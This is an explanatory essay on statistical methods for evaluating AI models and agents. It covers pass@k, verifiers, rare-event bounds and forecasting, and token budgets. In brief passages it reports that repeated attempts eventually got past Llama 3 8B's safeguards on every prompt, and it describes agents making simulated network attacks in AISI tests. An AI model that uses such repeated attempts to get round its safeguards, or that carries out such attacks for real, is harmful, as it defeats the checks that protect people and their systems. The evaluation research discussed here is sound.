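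The paper itself reports a pass^20 of 17.60% for Kimi K3, because it raises each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. A task solved 19 times out of 20 then counts as 0.95^20, or 36%, of a success, while the unbiased estimate would count it as zero. Li and colleagues chose this method because the unbiased estimate puts most weak models near zero, which makes them hard to tell apart. But the published figure for Opus 5, 47.53%, is the same as its strict count, so the comparison favors Kimi K3. The published gap between the two models is 30 points, and on strict counts it is 34.

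Some of the failures that lower pass^20 aren't caused by the model. Thinkingbox counts connection errors with the model's provider as failures. If 1% of attempts were lost this way, a flawless agent would score only 82% on pass^20. The simulated customer also words its replies differently each time, which seems fair, since real customers do too. But the simulated customer always cooperates, while real customers can misremember things or lose patience.

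The gap appears in other kinds of work. Hamdi and colleagues set 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how structures bend and deform. With a simple harness that let it run and revise its code, Claude Opus 5 had a pass@3 of 96.5% and a pass^3 of 77.1%. Each task is worth almost six points, so small differences between models mean little, but the 19-point gap is between two scores calculated from the same attempts at the same tasks.

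### Someone has to recognise the success

On the pass@20 figures, Kimi K3 looks like the best choice for a business that can run every request 20 times and identify the successful run. The evaluator can identify it because she has the correct final database for every task. A hotel has no such database to check against, because it needs the agent to produce it.

A high pass@k is only useful to someone with a verifier. Suppose each of an agent's attempts independently has a 10% chance of success. Its pass@20, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. If the user's verifier accepts every right answer but also 10% of the wrong ones, and she takes the first answer it accepts, her chance of getting a right answer from those 20 attempts is about 52%.

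1. On any attempt, the checker accepts a right answer with probability 0.10.
2. It accepts a wrong answer with probability 0.90 × 0.10, or 0.09.
3. An accepted answer is therefore right with probability 0.10/0.19, or 52.6%.
4. The checker accepts something within 20 attempts 98.5% of the time, so the user gets a right answer about 52% of the time.

A checker that is wrong about only one bad answer in ten has cut 88% to 52%. More attempts won't help much, because step 3 sets a ceiling of 52.6% however long she continues. In general, if the checker accepts a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, the proportion of accepted answers that are right is

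ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The rarer success is, the better the checker has to be. If an agent succeeds on 1% of attempts, only about 9% of the answers the same checker accepts are right.

The most readily available checks are much worse than this. Li and colleagues looked at nearly 80,000 failed Thinkingbox runs and counted how many would have passed simple checks. In 85% of them, the agent had finished normally with a closing message. In 67%, it had also changed the records and received no error from its last tool call. If a checker accepts every right answer and 67% of wrong ones, an agent with a 10% success rate delivers a right answer about 14% of the time, which is hardly better than a single attempt with no checker.

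Automated tests are stricter, but they can still pass flawed work. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to refactor programs, which means tidying the code without changing its behaviour. Judged by tests alone, every model would have passed 60% to 80% of the time. Many of the programs that passed the tests failed a checklist written by professional engineers, often because the agent had left old code behind or hadn't removed the duplication it was supposed to.

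An agent can easily check its own work, but its checks can contain the same mistakes. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 runs in which an agent submitted wrong code. The most common fault, found in 73% of the runs, was that the agent's tests covered too few cases. In 28%, the tests contained the same error as the program. Models that were good at writing programs weren't always good at testing them. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the most correct programs (87% of those it attempted without running any code), but only half of its tests both accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 82% on programs and 83% on tests. When the researchers split the work between a coding agent and a separate testing agent, the best pairing raised pass^3 to 88.8%.

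Some users do have a nearly perfect verifier. A mathematician working in a formal proof language can have a computer check every step, and a burglar can see whether the safe is open. For these users, pass@k is close to the success rate they would get, provided that failed attempts do no damage. Thinkingbox resets the database before each attempt, which a real company can't do. In 43% of the failed runs, the agent left a change it shouldn't have made, such as a duplicate record, and without a reset the next attempt would have started with that change in place.

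In best-of-n selection, a user runs all n attempts and keeps the one that the verifier scores highest, instead of taking the first acceptable answer. The success rate equals pass@n with a perfect verifier and pass@1 with one that scores at random. A report that gives a best-of-n score should therefore state how the answer was selected and whether a user could select it the same way.

### Voting

When answers are short enough to compare, the user can take the most common one instead of using a verifier. If a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time, the majority answer from five attempts is right 68% of the time, and this approaches 100% as attempts are added. If the model is right 40% of the time, the majority answer from five attempts is right only 32% of the time, and adding attempts lowers accuracy further.

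When a task has many possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. A model that gives the right number on 30% of attempts will do very well with enough votes if its other attempts are scattered over dozens of different numbers, but if 40% of its attempts make the same mistake, that mistake will win. With enough votes, the score becomes the share of tasks on which the model's most common answer is right. Voting therefore makes an erratic system settle on one answer per task, whether that answer is right or wrong, but it can't pick out the rare successes that raise pass@k. It also doesn't suit long programs or a sequence of changes to a database, because two correct attempts are seldom identical.

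### Temperature

How much a model's attempts differ depends partly on its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks each token. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 80% and the only alternative 20%. At a temperature of 1, it picks the more likely token 80% of the time. This rises to 94% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 67% at 2. At 0, the model always picks the more likely token.

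If nothing else varied, a temperature of 0 would make all attempts at a task identical, and pass@1, pass@k and pass^k would be equal. Raising the temperature makes the model more likely to find an unusual solution, which tends to help pass@k, but also more likely to make a mistake in a good one. An evaluator who wants a high pass@100 and one who wants a high pass^5 may therefore choose different temperatures for the same model, and any comparison of their results should state the difference. Evaluators can't set the temperature of some leading models, as Li and colleagues found with o3-pro.

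Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't reliably make an agent dependable. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested this on OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks. They set the temperature to 0 and removed the small variations caused by how a server groups requests. With both changes, the share of tasks solved three times out of three rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one agent and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a third. For all three agents, this share remained well below the average success rate, because the computer doesn't behave identically every time and a small early difference can change everything after it.

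Unclear instructions mattered more for the stronger agents. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the tasks to state exactly what the grader would check, an agent based on GPT-5 rose from 45% to 58% on the same measure. Some apparent unreliability therefore comes from an agent making a different reasonable guess each time about what the user wants. Users write unclear instructions too, so whether an evaluator should remove the ambiguity depends on her purpose.

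### Does reinforcement learning add ability or make successes more frequent?

Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the training makes the successful ones more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) used pass@k to compare models trained this way with their base models, the versions before this training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarises the results by saying that training often raised pass@1 but did not raise, and sometimes lowered, pass@k at large k. On this view, reinforcement learning mostly makes the model more consistent at what it could already do.

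A hypothetical example shows how training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@100. Before training, a model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After training, it uses only the approach that works for A, so its success rate rises to 90% on A and falls to zero on B. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while average pass@100 falls from 93% to 50%.

A plausible explanation for the finding is that training can only reinforce successes that occur, so a problem the model never solves during training teaches it nothing. This limit applies to one way of training, and the replies have tried to get past it. *ProRL* (2025) argued that training for much longer does expand what a model can solve. The 2026 curriculum paper argues that the choice and order of training problems can do so too. Under the test it proposes, training has expanded what a model can solve if the trained model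 solves problems that the base model couldn't solve within the same large number of attempts.

The dispute is partly about what counts as being able to do something. A language model gives almost any text a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts the base model "can" solve nearly everything, and the claim that training adds nothing becomes trivially true. A very large k also makes lucky guesses more likely to succeed. If the answer to a maths problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 63% chance of hitting it at least once in a thousand attempts. The comparison is informative only when k is small enough that a success is unlikely to be a guess, or when someone also checks the reasoning.

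Recent evidence mostly favours Yue and colleagues for ordinary amounts of training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong at temperature 0 before training and right afterwards. Before training, the model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts, and 23.5% of its single attempts were correct, so these abilities were hardly hidden. The study also found that much of the improvement from short training came from formatting answers properly, and that longer training added a modest gain in reasoning.

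The second case involves a larger model and more realistic work. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on tasks like those in Thinkingbox, and its pass@1 on the benchmark rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu found no statistically significant difference between the original and trained versions in pass@5 or pass@20. The trained model had become more consistent on tasks the original could sometimes solve, though not on all of them. Its success rate rose on 291 tasks and fell on 126.

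This result is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general than it first appears. Before training, Li and colleagues removed the tasks that the model seemed to solve less than 8% of the time. This saved computing time, because such tasks rarely produce a success to learn from, but it also gave the model little opportunity to learn the tasks that would have raised pass@20. Neither study covers the leading companies' own models, which may have had far more reinforcement learning.

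Even if Yue and colleagues are right, their finding is worrying for someone testing a model for hazards. A model that manages a dangerous task once in 64 attempts has a pass@1 of under 2%, and further training could make that rare success routine without adding any new ability. Evaluators could therefore treat a high pass@k as an early warning. Milletarì and Kundu caution that it is no more than an early warning, because pass@k describes repeated attempts by the current model and neither predicts nor limits what the model will do after more training.

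## Estimating successes too rare to appear in the test

Suppose an agent fails all 100 of its attempts at a task. Its estimated success rate is 0%, but the true rate, p, could be higher. The evaluator can work out how much higher:

1. If the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n.
2. This chance shrinks as p grows, so she looks for the value of p at which it falls to 5%.
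3. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all n independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 100 attempts, the bound is 2.95%, because at any higher success rate, 100 straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. Above about 30 attempts, 3/n is a good approximation. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect.

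A bound of 3% gives little assurance when a system has many users. If an outcome has a probability of 0.1%, there is about a 90% chance that it won't occur in 100 attempts (0.999^100). In 10,000 uses it will occur ten times on average, and the chance that it never occurs is below 1 in 20,000.

Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times if a billion people run agents continuously. An evaluator would need about three billion attempts without a failure to rule out that rate.

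The bound also assumes that the verifier would have recognised any success. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical studies, tells reviewers who find no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a verifier rejects half of all correct solutions, 100 recorded failures give a bound of about 6% instead of 3%.

### Attempts that fail together

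Suppose the 100 attempts were ten at each of ten tasks, and the evaluator wants to know the average success rate on tasks of that kind. In the worst case, all attempts at the same task have the same outcome, so she has only ten independent results and the bound rises from 3% to 26%. A faulty harness can also make every attempt fail, and the bound then no longer applies once someone fixes the harness.

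Attempts in real use may not be independent either. A programmer who reads an error message and changes her request has a better chance on the second attempt than on the first. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) assumes fresh attempts with a fixed success rate, which excludes methods that learn from earlier failures. A forecast based on this assumption can be too low for a user who learns from failed attempts.

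### How the share of solved tasks grows

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeated attempts helped the models of the time. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, one model solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt each and 56% with 250. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, a small model called Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000.

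They found that average pass@k often roughly followed

pass@k ≈ exp(−a × k^(−b))

where a and b are positive constants fitted to the data. Once most tasks are solved, the unsolved share is close to a × k^(−b), which is a power law. If b is 0.5, for example, making 100 times as many attempts divides the unsolved share by ten. The fit was approximate, and one model's results on formal maths proofs clearly departed from it.

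A power-law decline is surprisingly slow, because for a single task the chance of no success in k attempts, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to the spread of difficulty across tasks.

If a benchmark's success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the expected share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 50% after one attempt, 10% after nine and 1% after 99. This is the average of (1 − p)^k over that range, where p is a task's success rate on each attempt. By contrast, a single task with a 50% success rate has only a 0.2% chance of being unsolved after nine attempts. The benchmark average falls more slowly because the easy tasks are soon solved and the very hard ones remain. The tasks still unsolved after k attempts are roughly those with success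 rates below 1/k, which make up about 1/k of the benchmark.

More generally, if the share of tasks with success rates below x shrinks in proportion to x^b as x approaches zero, the share still unsolved after k attempts eventually shrinks in proportion to k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues prove this and, under mild conditions, the converse. On 128 maths problems, they confirmed that the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with more attempts, while the average followed a power law.

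Llama 3 8B was an exception in a test of how often repeated attempts got past models' safeguards. The attempts eventually succeeded on every prompt, and because there was no tail of very hard cases, the average success rate improved faster than any power law.

Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because benchmark designers deliberately include tasks with a wide range of difficulty. If so, an exponent measured on one benchmark may not apply to a firm's own mix of tasks.

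### How far the curve can be extended

To forecast pass@k for k larger than the number of attempts per task, such as pass@1,000 from 100 attempts, Kazdan and colleagues fit a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to the spread of success rates across tasks and calculate pass@k from it. A more obvious method is to plot pass@k on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line, which assumes a power law. They object that the points on the plot aren't independent, because they all come from the same attempts, and that the power law may appear only at much larger k.

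Kazdan and colleagues also make more attempts at the hardest tasks. Whether a task's success rate is 25% or 75% hardly matters for pass@1,000, because the model will almost certainly solve it within 1,000 attempts either way. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of earlier methods when checked against 10,000 real attempts per task.

Any such forecast depends on the assumed distribution of success rates across tasks. Suppose half the tasks are still unsolved after 100 attempts. If every task has the same success rate, 1,000 attempts will leave 0.1% unsolved. If half the tasks are impossible and the rest are easy, 1,000 attempts will leave 50% unsolved. The number of successes on each task would distinguish these two extremes, but it can't determine the distribution in general.

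Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n attempts per task determine average pass@k only up to k = n, apart from special cases. Beyond n, different distributions of task difficulty can produce the same pattern of successes but different forecasts of pass@k, and testing more tasks doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Using data released by Brown and colleagues, they found that with 16 attempts per task and no sampling error, the share of tasks still unsolved after 1,000 attempts was uncertain by a factor of between 1.5 and 2,612, depending on the model and benchmark.

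More attempts per task can greatly reduce the uncertainty. With 64 attempts, it fell to about 3% on the two maths cases where it had been worst. But the beta method can be badly wrong on an unusual benchmark. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, one very hard problem accounted for nearly all the failures that remained after many attempts. With one way of estimating success rates, the beta forecast understated these failures by a factor of at least 85.

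Even 10,000 attempts may not be enough to tell whether a model can solve a problem. In the released data, Llama 3 70B failed every attempt at 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems. For any one of these problems, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.03%. At that rate, another 10,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of solving it, but it could also be impossible for the model.

### Forecasting from the highest probabilities

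So far, the evaluator has repeated a fixed set of tasks, but users also write new requests, and a rare behaviour may depend on an unusual one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a test of only a few hundred requests to forecast how likely the behaviour will be on the worst request among many thousands.

They start with the probability that each request produces the behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. If the behaviour is writing one particular text, the evaluator can calculate this probability without waiting for it to happen, by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens in that text. The forecast then has five steps:

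1. Draw m requests, typically 100 to 1,000, and find the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the fraction of requests that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that fraction against the score.
5. Extend the line to the point where the fraction is 1/n, and convert the score back to a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n requests.

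The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. The largest values from many distributions tend toward one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern, under which the line becomes straight far enough into the tail. They justify this partly by analogy with other regularities in language models, but don't prove that it must hold.

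In a simplified example with two points instead of ten, the top 1% of requests have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^−6, and the top 0.1% have probabilities of at least 10^−4. Going from the top 1% to the top 0.1% multiplies the exponent by two-thirds. Extending the straight line through these points multiplies it by two-thirds again for each further factor of ten, which gives 10^−2.67 (0.2%) for the worst of 10,000 requests and 10^−1.78 (1.7%) for the worst of 100,000.

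To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 target outputs. They made forecasts from small subsets and compared them with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 held-out requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 requests were used to forecast for 90,000. Some misses were much larger, since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50.

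A simpler method fitted a bell curve to all the scores, instead of a line to the top ten, and had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error in a hazard test.

The forecasts were less useful when Jones and colleagues used them to choose which of two models should generate further test requests under a fixed budget. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common answer. The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten requests happen to rank highest. In these experiments, they covered at most about 1,000 times as many requests as the test, so their accuracy for billions of requests is unproven.

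The combined risk across all requests matters, as well as the risk from the worst one. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1-in-10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, at least one will almost certainly produce it, even though each looks safe on its own.

### Making the rare outcome common

Evaluators who can alter the model can also use importance sampling. They make a version that produces the outcome more often and sample from it. To correct for the change, they weight each occurrence by the original model's probability of writing that text, divided by the altered version's probability of writing it.

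Suppose the altered model produces the outcome on 250 of 500 attempts, and each of those outputs is 5,000 times less likely under the original. The estimate for the original is (250/500) × (1/5,000), or 1 in 10,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports estimating probabilities of about this size with 500 samples. An outcome this rare would not appear in 500 ordinary attempts 95% of the time.

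The altered model has to make every route to the outcome more likely. If it misses a route that the original sometimes takes, the estimate will usually be too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* therefore looks for an altered model that raises the probability of every route by a similar factor.

### Counting items that never appeared

Some evaluators want to know how many different things a model can produce, such as how many theorems it can name. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they trap. If they have caught many species only once, there are probably many others they have not caught.

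*A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* derives an estimate of how many new species a second sample of the same size will contain. The same argument works for theorems:

1. Suppose a theorem appears λ times on average in a sample of this size, with the actual number following a Poisson distribution. The chance that it doesn't appear at all is e^(−λ).
2. The chance that it is missing from the first sample but present in the second is e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−λ)).
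3. Expanding the bracket turns this into e^(−λ) × (λ − λ²/2 + λ³/6 − …). These terms are the chances of seeing the theorem exactly once, exactly twice, exactly three times and so on, with alternating signs.
4. Adding over all theorems and using the observed counts gives

expected new theorems ≈ n₁ − n₂ + n₃ − n₄ + …

where n₁ is the number of theorems seen once, n₂ the number seen twice, and so on.

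Suppose 40 answers contain 24 different theorems. Of these, 14 appear once, six appear twice, two appear three times and two appear four times. The formula gives 14 − 6 + 2 − 2 = 8, so another 40 answers should add about eight new theorems.

Estimates for a much larger second sample are far less reliable. For a second sample t times as large as the first, the estimate becomes t × n₁ − t² × n₂ + t³ × n₃ − …, and with t = 10 these counts give −18,460 new theorems. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a smoothed version, which gives the later terms rapidly shrinking weights. But this sample is too small for smoothing to make the estimate reliable. The smoothed estimate is about 10 new theorems at one of the paper's settings and −33 at another.

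Their method, KnowSum, uses far more data. They asked each of nine models for 20 theorems at a time and repeated the query 30,000 times. They checked the names against Wikipedia and mathematical databases, merged duplicates, and estimated how many more theorems would appear with 100 times as many queries.

| Model | Different theorems named | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 |
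| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 |

ChatGPT-4o named fewer theorems than ChatGPT-3.5 but has a higher estimated total, because more of its answers were rare. When Li, Xin and colleagues held back part of the data, their predictions closely matched the number of new theorems in it. But these checks extended to at most three times as many queries, so the totals in the table depend on an extrapolation about 30 times longer than any they tested.

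The totals are also implausible as measures of knowledge, since they would mean that Claude 3.7 Sonnet knows less than a sixth as many theorems as Llama 3 3B, a much smaller model. More likely, Claude kept giving the same famous examples when asked for a list. KnowSum estimates what more of the same prompting would produce. A different prompt, such as a request for theorems from one branch of mathematics, could produce many others. Li, Xin and colleagues also acknowledge that naming a theorem is not the same as understanding it.

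### Unfamiliar prompts and missing successes

A bound or forecast applies only to prompts like those in the test. Suppose 1% of users write detailed instructions that succeed 5% of the time, while everyone else writes short requests that never succeed. An evaluator who tries 1,000 short requests gets an upper bound of 0.3%. This is correct for short requests, but the skilled users' success rate is more than 16 times that bound. Jones and colleagues drew their test and held-out requests from the same source, so their accuracy figures don't show how well forecasts hold up when users write different kinds of prompts. They suggest using past requests or a small public trial to make the test more representative, though people trying to misuse a model may change their approach as they learn how it responds.

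Extrapolation is weakest when there are no successes. Brown and colleagues gave the Pythia models, an older family of small language models, 10,000 attempts at each CodeContests problem, and none of the models solved any. Such a result leaves no curve to extend, and a distribution fitted to it will put every success rate at or near zero. The evaluator still has the upper bound of 0.03% per problem, but she can't tell whether a model would succeed once in 100,000 attempts or never.

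An evaluator can avoid this problem by calculating the probability directly, as Jones and colleagues did, if she can write down the output in advance. This is much less practical for a long agent task, which may have too many successful sequences of actions to list.

Evaluators can sometimes estimate a rare success rate by breaking the task into stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes writing a rare event's probability as a product of larger probabilities, each conditional on having reached the previous level. If a task has four stages and an agent passes each 10% of the time, it completes the whole task once in 10,000 attempts on average. The evaluator can measure each stage with 100 attempts by starting later stages from points the agent reached when it passed the previous stage.

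If all 100 attempts fail at the fourth stage, the upper bound is 3% for that stage and about 3 in 100,000 for the whole task. This is much tighter than the bound that 100 attempts at the whole task could give, but it treats the first three rates as exact. It also assumes that every way of completing the task passes through those four stages, and an agent that finds a shortcut could succeed far more often.

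## Setting the token budget and the harness

An agent can fail a task because it used up its token budget. Suppose an agent uses about a million tokens for each hour a task would take a skilled person. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, it has enough for a two-hour task but will fail every four-hour task, including those it could have solved with more tokens. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and the score doesn't show whether the agent was stuck or ran out of tokens.

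The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar pattern in real agents. Its *More compute, more capability* compares how long 289 software and cybersecurity tasks take a skilled person with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve them. Agents generally needed more tokens for tasks that take people longer, though individual tasks vary a lot. AISI also runs a simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, which it estimates would take an expert roughly 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

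It is unclear exactly how fast token use grows with task length. AISI reports that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and an hour-long one takes millions, but it also reports a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. These statements are inconsistent, because with an exponent of at most 1, an hour-long task should need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task.

### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

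McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much larger budgets help. "Inference compute" is the computing power spent on running a model, as opposed to training it. They ran six models, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks in the same simple harness. They added AISI's earlier results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models. They made three changes to the usual procedure:

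1. Larger budgets. Each attempt could use 5 to 30 million tokens on the main benchmarks, and up to 100 million on the cybersecurity ones.
2. Context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the record of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace the earlier part and carried on.
3. Repeated submissions. An agent could submit up to 999 answers within one attempt. In half of the attempts on the main benchmarks, it learned after each answer whether it was right. In the other half, it learned only that the answer had been saved.

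An attempt counted as a success from the moment the agent first submitted a correct answer, so one long attempt also gave a result for every smaller budget. The table shows how much the average score rose from the top of the usual budget range to the largest budget tested.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
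| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software problems | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied so much between models that the reported spread is almost as big as the average. The FrontierMath figure also comes from only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points equals between one and two problems.

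The software gains are small partly because the comparison starts from a generous budget. On the same two software benchmarks, AISI reports a gain of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Some published tests on these benchmarks stop at the equivalent of 1 million tokens or less, so they would miss most of that gain. Readers often can't tell which tests these are, because many sources don't report a token limit. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources and found that 42 gave none.

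On the cybersecurity tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. On simulated network attacks, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no plateau. The person running the agent needed no special skill to get these gains.

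McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as still improving if its score was rising by at least 1 point for each tenfold increase in tokens. This threshold equals a gain of 0.3 points over the last doubling of the budget, so with 100 tasks and five attempts at each, one or two late successes can decide whether a model has reached a plateau.

### Submitting again or starting again

Allowing more than one submission raised scores on all five main benchmarks, from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25 points if the agent was told whether each answer was right and 9 if it wasn't. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions from that benchmark because an agent with enough submissions could have found the right answers by guessing.

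Some of these gains depend on a verifier that users may not have. Even when the agent received no feedback, an attempt counted as a pass if any of its submissions was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-bench Pro, models tended to keep their correct answers, and the score didn't fall.

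An evaluator can also divide the budget among several attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts that each had a tenth of the tokens, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. At the largest budget, dividing the tokens raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the six models did worse. An exam question may need only a short answer, while a tenth of the budget may be too little to make progress on a hard maths problem.

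### Newer models and the speed of progress

Newer models generally scored higher at the largest budgets, except on HealthBench. The gains could come from solving new tasks, solving the same tasks more often, or using fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues separated these effects on six benchmarks, leaving out The Last Ones because it is a single task. Newer models solved a larger share of tasks at least twice on all six benchmarks, solved those tasks more consistently on five, and used fewer tokens on only four.

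Extra tokens also raised scores more for newer models on TerminalBench, FrontierMath and the cybersecurity tasks. On the other three benchmarks, a model's release date had little relation to how quickly its score rose as the budget grew. The finding that newer models gain more is therefore well supported for some kinds of work but is a poor guide to medical questions.

A small token budget can make progress look slower than a large one would, because it cuts off the long tasks on which newer models outperform older ones. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations over the same wide range of budgets, but they don't estimate the effect on the trend. AISI estimates it for cybersecurity, using the time horizon at an 80% success rate. For the current leading models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to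 14. Among models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A difference of that size would, for example, shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

Both trends can be correct, because one describes agents' progress with a small token budget and the other describes their progress with a large one. Forecasters should specify which trend they mean.

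### When more tokens buy nothing

Running out of tokens doesn't prove that the budget caused the failure. In the international exercise described by Seah and colleagues, testers ran two open-source models on Cybench, a set of 40 difficult cybersecurity tasks. Model E hit its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts, but doubling the limit to 5 million barely changed its success rate. Returns had diminished before 1 million tokens, and the model used the rest of its budget without making progress. Model F usually gave up long before reaching the limit.

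Evaluators can also vary a model's reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it thinks before it acts. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two models at three levels of effort on 161 office-style tasks, such as coordinating calendars and email.

| Model | Effort | Solved three times out of three | Tool calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Low | 57.8% | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Medium | 61.5% | 15.1 |
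| GPT-5.4 | High | 60.2% | 18.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 32.3% | 5.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Medium | 34.2% | 6.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 55.9% | 11.6 |

GPT-5.4 solved two fewer tasks at the high setting than at medium, a difference small enough to read as no gain. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained almost 22 points from the same change.

Gemini at high effort used its tools about as often as GPT-5.4 did at low effort, and their scores were similar. "Low" and "high" are each company's own labels, so one possible explanation is that GPT-5.4 was already doing enough work at its lowest setting that more would add little to its score. Gemini may have needed its highest setting to reach that point.

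A similar explanation may reconcile Model E with AISI's results. AISI says that many models used to level off quickly because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. It saw this change in cybersecurity with leading models from about November 2025, and it used compaction to help agents work for longer. More tokens help an agent that can notice an error and try something else, and a failed exploit or software test shows the agent that something went wrong. A medical answer provides no such signal, which may be why HealthBench scores stopped rising so early. With a larger budget, Model E only spent longer repeating unproductive work.

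These studies also changed different things, so a flat result from one doesn't contradict a rising result from the other. Ye and colleagues varied effort within attempts that produced a few thousand tokens of output, while AISI raised a limit, in the millions of tokens, on everything the model reads and writes.

### One model, two harnesses

The harness affects how many tokens an agent needs, so a budget that is generous in one harness can be tight in another. When Seah and colleagues' testers removed a tool for running Python code, Model E's token use on an easier set of tasks rose 13-fold.

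The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, and an agent has to explore each one to discover its rules and goal. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in one harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% in the other, at a cost of $19,000.

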